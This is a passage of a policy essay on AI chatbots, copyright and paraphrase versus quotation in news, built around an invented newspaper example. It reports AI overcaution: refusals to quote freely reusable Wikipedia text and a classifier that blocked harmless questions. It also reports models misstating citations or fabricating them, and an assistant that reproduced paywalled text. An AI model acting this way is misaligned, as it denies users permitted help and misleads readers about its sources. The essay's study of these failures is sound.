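A month before these rulings, the U.S. Copyright Office took a position close to Chhabria's. Its report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, acknowledges that dilution is "uncharted territory" but points out that the statute refers to any "effect" on the market. The Office also worried about imitation of an author's style, which copyright doesn't protect by itself. Courts don't have to follow the report, and in 2026 it was still a pre-publication version, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026).

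Critics reply that copyright is supposed to produce more competition. Public Knowledge's *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office’s Report on AI* calls dilution a fringe theory that treats too much creative work as a harm. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, objects to counting new, non-infringing works as harm merely because they belong to the same genre.

Judge Stein now has both positions before him. In the book cases, OpenAI argues that its use of the books doesn't substitute for them as a matter of law and that dilution isn't a harm courts can recognize. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that several outside briefs also argue against the dilution theory. The federal government sided with OpenAI on this point in its September 1 statement, despite the Copyright Office's report. According to Lowenstein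 Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the government argues that the fourth factor requires substitution and that general competition isn't enough.

The United States (2026) also opposes license fees, warning that perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them, which would reduce competition among developers. Chhabria thought developers would find a way to pay. But he noted in his opinion that Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses, which few startups could match.

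The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, says that a market for AI licenses already exists and that losing it is a real harm. Its brief cites deals such as OpenAI's with the Associated Press and Amazon's with The New York Times. Matthew Sag, the law professor who criticized the *Game of Thrones* ruling, responds in a brief filed for neither side (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, 2026). He argues that some license fees pay for access or for avoiding a lawsuit, so they don't establish a broader market in permission to train. He also considers internet-scale licensing impossible.

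Sag also rejects the dilution theory, because he thinks individual rights are "a poor fit for the speculative collective harms" it describes. For example, a flood of AI-generated romance novels would hurt every romance novelist about equally, including those whose books the model never trained on, but only novelists whose books the developer copied could sue.

He does allow that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances. He seems to mean that the replacement need not infringe but must attract readers through something expressive that it got from the author's work. A model fine-tuned on one novelist's complete books to write more like them would be a likely source of such replacements. Chakrabarty and colleagues would similarly deny fair use to a model tuned on one author's works to imitate that author, but they think a general-purpose model has a stronger claim.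 On either view, suppressing exact repetition wouldn't settle whether the use is fair, since the fine-tuned models in their study already avoided it.

### Readers who wanted only the facts

The middle position helps novelists more than newspapers, because readers want a chatbot's news answer mostly for its facts, which nobody owns. The Copyright Office says that users won't pay for an article if a chatbot's answer satisfies their need for it. In a footnote, however, it describes an appeals court's ruling on Google Books, which shows short snippets of books in search results. The court accepted that a book might lose a sale when a snippet gives a reader the single fact they needed, but held that copyright doesn't protect against that loss.

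The two statements are compatible if a loss counts only when the answer satisfied the reader with the author's expression. To estimate that share of the loss, we can compare the answer with one that gives all the same facts in new sentences and a new order:

loss from copied expression = visits left by the facts-only answer − visits left by the actual answer

No court has adopted this formula, but it shows how little of the loss copyright may cover. Suppose that the facts-only answer would leave the newspaper 1,050 of its 10,000 visits. The verbatim answer left 400, so copying the expression accounts for 650 of the lost visits. The close paraphrase left 1,000, so its copied expression accounts for only 50. Rewording the article removes more than 90% of the loss that would count under copyright, but nine in ten readers still don't visit the newspaper.

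The same problem affects Chhabria's view that news is especially vulnerable to dilution. Older cases allowed a company to copy software to make competing products. Chhabria treated those cases as different because the products didn't benefit from the copied software's creative expression, whereas language models write better after training on expressive books. But a chatbot telling someone about the pier benefits far more from the reporter's discovery than from the reporter's prose. His reasoning is therefore stronger for novels than for news, although he expected news publishers to suffer more.

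Other rules don't entirely close this gap. Ross lost partly because it meant to build a substitute for Westlaw, but it had also copied the expression in Westlaw's headnotes. Szpunar's proposed test in *Like Company* requires both that the article's presentation be recognizable in the chatbot's answer and that the publisher lose a reader, at least where the chatbot obtained the article lawfully.

### Who pays for the reporting

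The argument for still treating the loss as a wrong is that finding things out costs money. Suppose the pier investigation costs the newspaper $20,000 and each visit brings in an average of $2.50 from advertising and new subscriptions. With 10,000 visits, the newspaper earns $25,000 and can afford another investigation. If a close paraphrase cuts visits to 1,000, it earns $2,500. Even a 38% fall in visits, the effect that Agarwal and Sen measured, would reduce its earnings to $15,500, which is $4,500 less than the investigation cost. An editor who expects such a loss may not assign a reporter to the story, which would leave the chatbot with nothing to paraphrase.

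Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe this danger as a possible feedback loop, in which lost traffic leads to less content and therefore worse answers. Evidence of such a loop is still limited. They cite studies finding that people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a programming forum, after ChatGPT appeared, and weaker evidence that editing declined on Wikipedia. Neither site pays its contributors, and people might post less because they have fewer questions. Investigative reporting depends more on money, but some newspapers fund it with donations or do it for prestige, and would continue at a loss.

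The reply is that information is most useful when people can share it freely. Once the reporter has established that the landing is unsafe, telling another passenger costs nothing, and charging for the news keeps some passengers in danger. A right to the facts would also stop not just chatbots but the rival newspapers, local historians and radio stations that repeat what a reporter discovered. Courts have refused to make those others pay for it.

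The arithmetic partly supports this reply. The two-sentence summary leaves the newspaper with 4,000 visits and $10,000, which is also too little to cover the investigation. Few people would say such a summary wrongs the newspaper, so an answer can't wrong a newspaper just by reducing its revenue.

But the reply is a better defense of the summary than of the close paraphrase. All 10,000 people already get the warning about the pier from the summary. The paraphrase adds the rest of the story for the 3,000 who wanted it, and most of them could have got that from the newspaper. The public gains from the paraphrase mainly where those readers couldn't afford the article or wouldn't have opened it. For overviews in general, Agarwal and Sen found no gain in satisfaction to offset the lost visits, although people rating two weeks of searches might not notice saving a minute on some of them.

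## Choosing a remedy, with one case worked through

If a short summary of the pier investigation warns passengers as well as a full paraphrase would, a chatbot can often just give the summary. But some readers need more detail, and a developer also has to consider credit, copyright and who claims the work. These considerations can conflict even for a single article.

### One article, four answers

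Suppose the pier investigation is a subscriber-only, 1,000-word feature in the *Harbor Courier*, an invented newspaper. The reporter opens with the insurer's letter and works back to the winter storm. A blogger asks a chatbot for an account of the article and posts the reply under their own name.

The chatbot could reproduce 300 words verbatim, in quotation marks, and name the *Courier*. It could write a 900-word close paraphrase that keeps the reporter's order and detail, either without a source or with a link to the article. Or it could write this 80-word summary:

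"For eleven years the port authority ran ferries from a pier it knew was rotting, according to an investigation by the Harbor Courier. Divers had reported damaged pilings, but officials shelved the findings and twice hired a contractor to cover cracks with paint. They paid for repairs only once an insurer was ready to drop the authority. The full article, for subscribers only, names the three officials who approved the painting and includes the divers' report, photographs and the insurer's letter."

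The last column of the table is based on the previous section's invented audience of 10,000, 6,000 of whom wanted only the main finding, and on the assumption that the extract contains that finding.

| Answer | Longest shared run | Originality | Infringement (US) | Attribution | Readers who still need the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300-word extract, marked and credited | 300 words | Passes | Takes protected expression; fair use doubtful | Passes | 4,000 |
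| 900-word close paraphrase, no credit | Under 5 words | Fails | Probably too similar; fair use doubtful | Fails | 1,000 |
| The same paraphrase with a link | Under 5 words | Passes, but adds nothing | Same as without the link | Passes | 1,000 |
| 80-word credited summary | Under 5 words | Passes | Very unlikely | Passes | 4,000 |

A filter that blocks long runs of matching text would stop only the extract. But the extract does better than the uncredited paraphrase on originality, attribution and substitution, and about as badly on infringement. If training led the model to give the paraphrase instead, the newspaper would no longer be credited. It would also lose another 3,000 visits, mostly because the paraphrase is much longer than the extract.

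Judges could disagree about the extract. It takes 30% of the article without commenting on it, which makes fair use hard to argue, but a blogger who quoted the same words to dispute the reporting would have a better case. European law has a separate exception for quotation, and Scharrenberg and Sun turned its conditions into a checklist for a language model to apply. They give the most weight to whether the text contains a quotation and has a legitimate purpose, then to fair practice and attribution, and the least to whether the quotation could replace the source and whether the source was already public. A close paraphrase doesn't seem to qualify, even if it credits the newspaper, because it quotes nothing.

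The *Courier* would rely on the Comline ruling to challenge the paraphrases, since the chatbot kept an order that the reporter had to devise. The blogger would answer that nearly everything in the article is fact.

The summary is safe in the United States, but it might infringe in Europe under Advocate General Szpunar's proposed test if the chatbot got around the paywall. American publishers also complain about access. According to PPC Land, CNN's May 2026 complaint against the AI company Perplexity describes a browser assistant that reproduced text from a paywalled article while the subscription prompt was on the same screen.

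Teachers would disagree mainly about the paraphrase with a link. A student who handed it in would not have plagiarized under the Council of Writing Program Administrators' definition, because the link acknowledges the source. But the whole essay would be the reporter's work reworded, so many teachers would still fail it. They might also fail the summary, even if it is fair to the newspaper, because the chatbot wrote it.

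### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | Attribution | Originality | Infringement | Market substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief quotation with credit | Yes | Yes: the marks show what is borrowed | Usually | Mostly |
| Shorter summary in a new structure | Only if it names the source | Partly | Mostly for news, less for fiction | Partly |
| Link | Yes, if it goes to the right page | Partly | No | Barely |
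| License and payment | Only if the contract requires credit | No | Yes, for the uses it covers | Pays for the loss |
| Leaving the work out of training | No | No | Only for training copies | Not if the chatbot can fetch the article |
| Refusal | Leaves nothing to credit | Leaves nothing to claim | Yes | Yes, unless the user finds a rewrite elsewhere |

Of these remedies, only a license lets a chatbot give the long answer and still pays for the reporting. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) describes testimony by Mark Gray, a copyright lawyer at OpenAI, who cited the company's contract with the Associated Press and its work to display more excerpts from original news sources. So OpenAI suppresses some exact passages while arranging to show others, which makes sense if the objection was to the lack of permission and not to the words.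 Gray also opposed a requirement to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. Without that information, a small paper like the *Courier* would have trouble knowing whether it had anything to charge for.

Publishers can also ask developers to leave their work out of training data. OpenAI says in its *GPT 6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* that it takes steps to identify and apply opt-out signals, including those in robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell crawlers what not to collect. But an opt-out on the *Courier*'s site doesn't cover a rival paper's rewrite of the investigation.

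Refusal works better when a user asks to see the article than when a user asks what it found. If the chatbot wouldn't discuss the findings at all, ferry passengers would miss a warning, even though nobody owns the findings.

For the *Courier*'s article, the best default is probably a short summary in a new order, with a link and perhaps one quoted sentence. A developer that wants its chatbot to give readers 900 words should pay for them. Neither choice stops the blogger from deleting the credit and presenting the summary as original work.

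### Training a model to quote

ParaPO trains a model to prefer a paraphrase to a memorized passage. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) trained models to do the reverse in *Verifiable by Design*, using a method called Quote-Tuning. They argue that readers can check an exact quotation much more easily than a reworded claim.

They began by measuring how much of an answer x already appears word for word in a trusted collection C, in this case Wikipedia:

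QUIP(x) = (25-character runs in x that also occur in C) / (all 25-character runs in x)

A 100-character answer contains 76 overlapping runs of 25 characters. If its first 60 characters match Wikipedia and the rest is new, 36 of those runs match and the score is 47%. Zhang and colleagues used a Bloom filter to look up the runs quickly. MemFree uses the same kind of index to block matches.

Next they took 20,000 questions that people had typed into Google and had the model answer each one several times. For each question, they looked for two answers of similar length, one of which quoted clearly more than the other. They trained the model on these pairs with ParaPO's loss, favoring the answer that quoted more, just as ParaPO favors the paraphrase over the original. Because the model had written both answers, the quotations fitted the question and the sentences around them.

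The table gives the average score, in percent. The middle column gives the score without training when the model writes 32 answers and software picks the one that quotes most.

| Task | Original model | Best of 32 answers | After Quote-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google questions | 34.9 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| Questions from a Reddit forum | 26.8 | 37.6 | 41.4 |
| Continuing a Wikipedia passage | 25.7 | 47.9 | 59.2 |

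On a test of truthfulness, the share of the trained model's answers that were both true and informative also rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. Its scores on four general ability tests each fell by less than two points.

Quote-Tuning only partly remedies missing credit. Twenty-five characters is about four or five words, and scattered fragments raise the score as much as one long quotation does. The model doesn't put the borrowed words in quotation marks or name the page they came from. A reader could trace them with a search engine, but would first have to suspect they were borrowed. Zhang and colleagues leave citations to future work. They also warn developers to quote only from carefully chosen public sources, because the same training could teach a model to recite private or copyrighted text.

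A developer could in principle combine the two approaches, so that a model quotes texts anyone may copy and summarizes the rest. ParaPO's switch for allowing or forbidding copying suggests that a model can learn this distinction, at least when an instruction specifies which rule applies.

Current models may not need special training to quote a page they are given. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhang) gave fourteen models sections of four clinical guidelines and told them to support every claim with a verbatim quotation. Eleven did so for more than 90% of their claims. Quoting from memory is riskier. In *GRACE* (2026), a study of Canadian law, two small models invented or garbled substantially more quotations without the statutes than with them.

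### What developers' published rules cover

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to respect creators' intellectual property while trying to be helpful, and gives two examples. If a user asks for a song's lyrics, the model should decline to give them in full and offer to analyze the themes. If a user asks to see a paywalled news article, the model should decline to bypass the paywall and ask what information the user is looking for. Either conversation could easily continue with a paraphrase, and this part of the Model Spec doesn't limit how closely a paraphrase may follow the original or how long it may be.

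A separate rule lets the model paraphrase, summarize or translate text that the user supplies, even when it would otherwise have to withhold the material. OpenAI reasons that this adds little risk because the user already has the text. The model should assume that the user has the right to provide it, but may not use a link or title to retrieve disallowed content. OpenAI wrote this rule mainly for dangerous and sensitive material. Its reasoning also applies to a *Courier* subscriber who wants notes on the article, but not to one who publishes the paraphrase for people who haven't paid.

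*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version of the rules, objects to treating lyrics and paywalled articles alike, because lyrics are usually free to read online. This is a fair point about lost readers, since the chatbot's answer would help someone avoid paying for the article.

Anthropic is stricter about exact words. In its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic tells its model Claude not to reproduce lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, even in part. Once Claude has refused, it should keep refusing narrower or reworded requests for the rest of the conversation, and offer to describe or analyze the work. Willison compares successive versions of these prompts in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). The rule first appeared on September 1, within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic,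 and Willison doubts the timing was a coincidence.

Anthropic also forbids copying a character in a drawing and changing only surface details. A different pose, color scheme or style doesn't make the drawing original, and Claude should judge a request by the finished picture as a whole. A similar rule for prose would cover close paraphrase, but the passage on copying doesn't include one. Anthropic also tells Claude to answer requests for an explanation with a high-level summary unless the user wants depth. Such summaries would let the *Courier* keep more of its readers, although Anthropic's stated aim is to avoid overwhelming the user.

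The rules that matter most for news may not be public. When Willison asked Claude about its instructions, Claude said the ones on web search and citation were in a part that Anthropic doesn't publish.

### How remedies go wrong

A developer can mistake a falling overlap score for success. *CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on five old novels until it had memorized much of them, then tried to suppress the copying. One method trained the model to prefer refusals over its own most heavily copied answers. The average share of a passage that it recited in long runs fell from 26.3% to 0.2%. But across 200 questions about the plots, the number of answers unusually close in meaning to the book went from 10 to 11. Human raters did see some improvement, flagging 32% of a sample of 50 answers as possible copying, down from 48%.

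The method also damaged the model, which repeated itself in loops in 58% of its answers to simple factual questions. A second model, Mistral 7B, mostly avoided the loops, but the number of its answers flagged for close meaning barely fell, from 23 to 22. A developer who tracked only recitation would have missed both problems, so the warning sign is an overlap score that falls while a measure of shared content stays level.

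Rewording can also introduce errors. Simple synonym software made obvious ones, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", but current models make subtler changes that are harder to notice. In the clinical study, Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. In one claim, the model told doctors to start low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation beside it gave only the dose and the purpose. In 40 of 645 claims, the model made a recommendation sound stronger than it was in the source, as changing "should" to "must" would.

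The guideline supported most of the details that the chatbot had given without evidence. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the guideline sections for the missing evidence, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. Readers can notice when evidence is missing because the source's words are next to the claim. If the chatbot gives only a paraphrase, they have to find the right sentence in the guideline themselves.

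Developers can also overcorrect, which shows when a model refuses to quote text that anyone may copy. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes GPT models that cited copyright when declining to repeat text from Wikipedia, which permits reuse. Anthropic's prompt makes an exception for lyrics and poems first published before 1929, but not for prose. Taken literally, it would stop Claude from quoting a paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, which was published in 1851. The cutoff is also a little early. *SHIELD* (2024) gives the US copyright term for renewed works of that period as 95 years, so lyrics and poems from 1929 and 1930 were also free to copy in the United States by September 2026.

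*CopyShield* included a more extreme case, in which a classifier read the model's internal states before it answered and replaced suspicious answers with a refusal. Only one of the 200 plot answers was then unusually close to a book, but mainly because the classifier had blocked 84% of them. It also blocked 16% of harmless factual questions, a category that included asking who Jonathan Harker is in *Dracula*. Developers can catch this overblocking by testing every safeguard on statutes, old novels and ordinary questions, where refusals should be close to zero.

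A credit can also point to the wrong page. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice when a legal citation leads to a page that doesn't support the argument. In about two thirds of the errors they missed, the models claimed that the page "expressly states" the point, or used similar wording. Of the hard cases that GPT-5 missed and that contained a quotation, 92% quoted words that weren't on the cited page. A simple text search would have caught these errors, but only because there were exact words to search for.

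Letting a model say it doesn't know isn't enough to prevent such errors. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) asked models which articles of Saudi and European data protection law applied to a question, and always let them answer that they were unsure. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, was right 60% of the time and fabricated a citation 24% of the time.

### When the exact words are better

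Exact quotation is better than rewording when a small change in wording could change what someone does, as with statutes, contracts, dosages and safety instructions. A tenant who asks whether a landlord "may" or "must" return a deposit needs the verb in the statute, which a paraphrase might change. Readers of a poem also need its exact words.

The same applies to what people say about themselves. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes software that drafts education plans for children from interviews with their parents. Its developers asked several models to extract the parents' concerns in the parents' own words. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched the transcript exactly, or 59.4% ignoring punctuation, compared with 95.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. The test covered only ten interviews, and the instructions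 didn't explicitly demand exact copying. But a teacher who read the plan would think the altered sentences were the parent's own words. Training raised one smaller model's rate from 25.0% to 81.0%.

Accusations also need exact words. Suppose the *Courier* had found this line in the harbor board's minutes: "Paint it and we'll get through August." A chatbot might reword it to say that the board expected paint to preserve the pier for the summer, which would make apparent evidence of a cover-up sound like an honest mistake. Quoting the seven words, with credit, would take almost nothing from the newspaper and would let readers judge the board.
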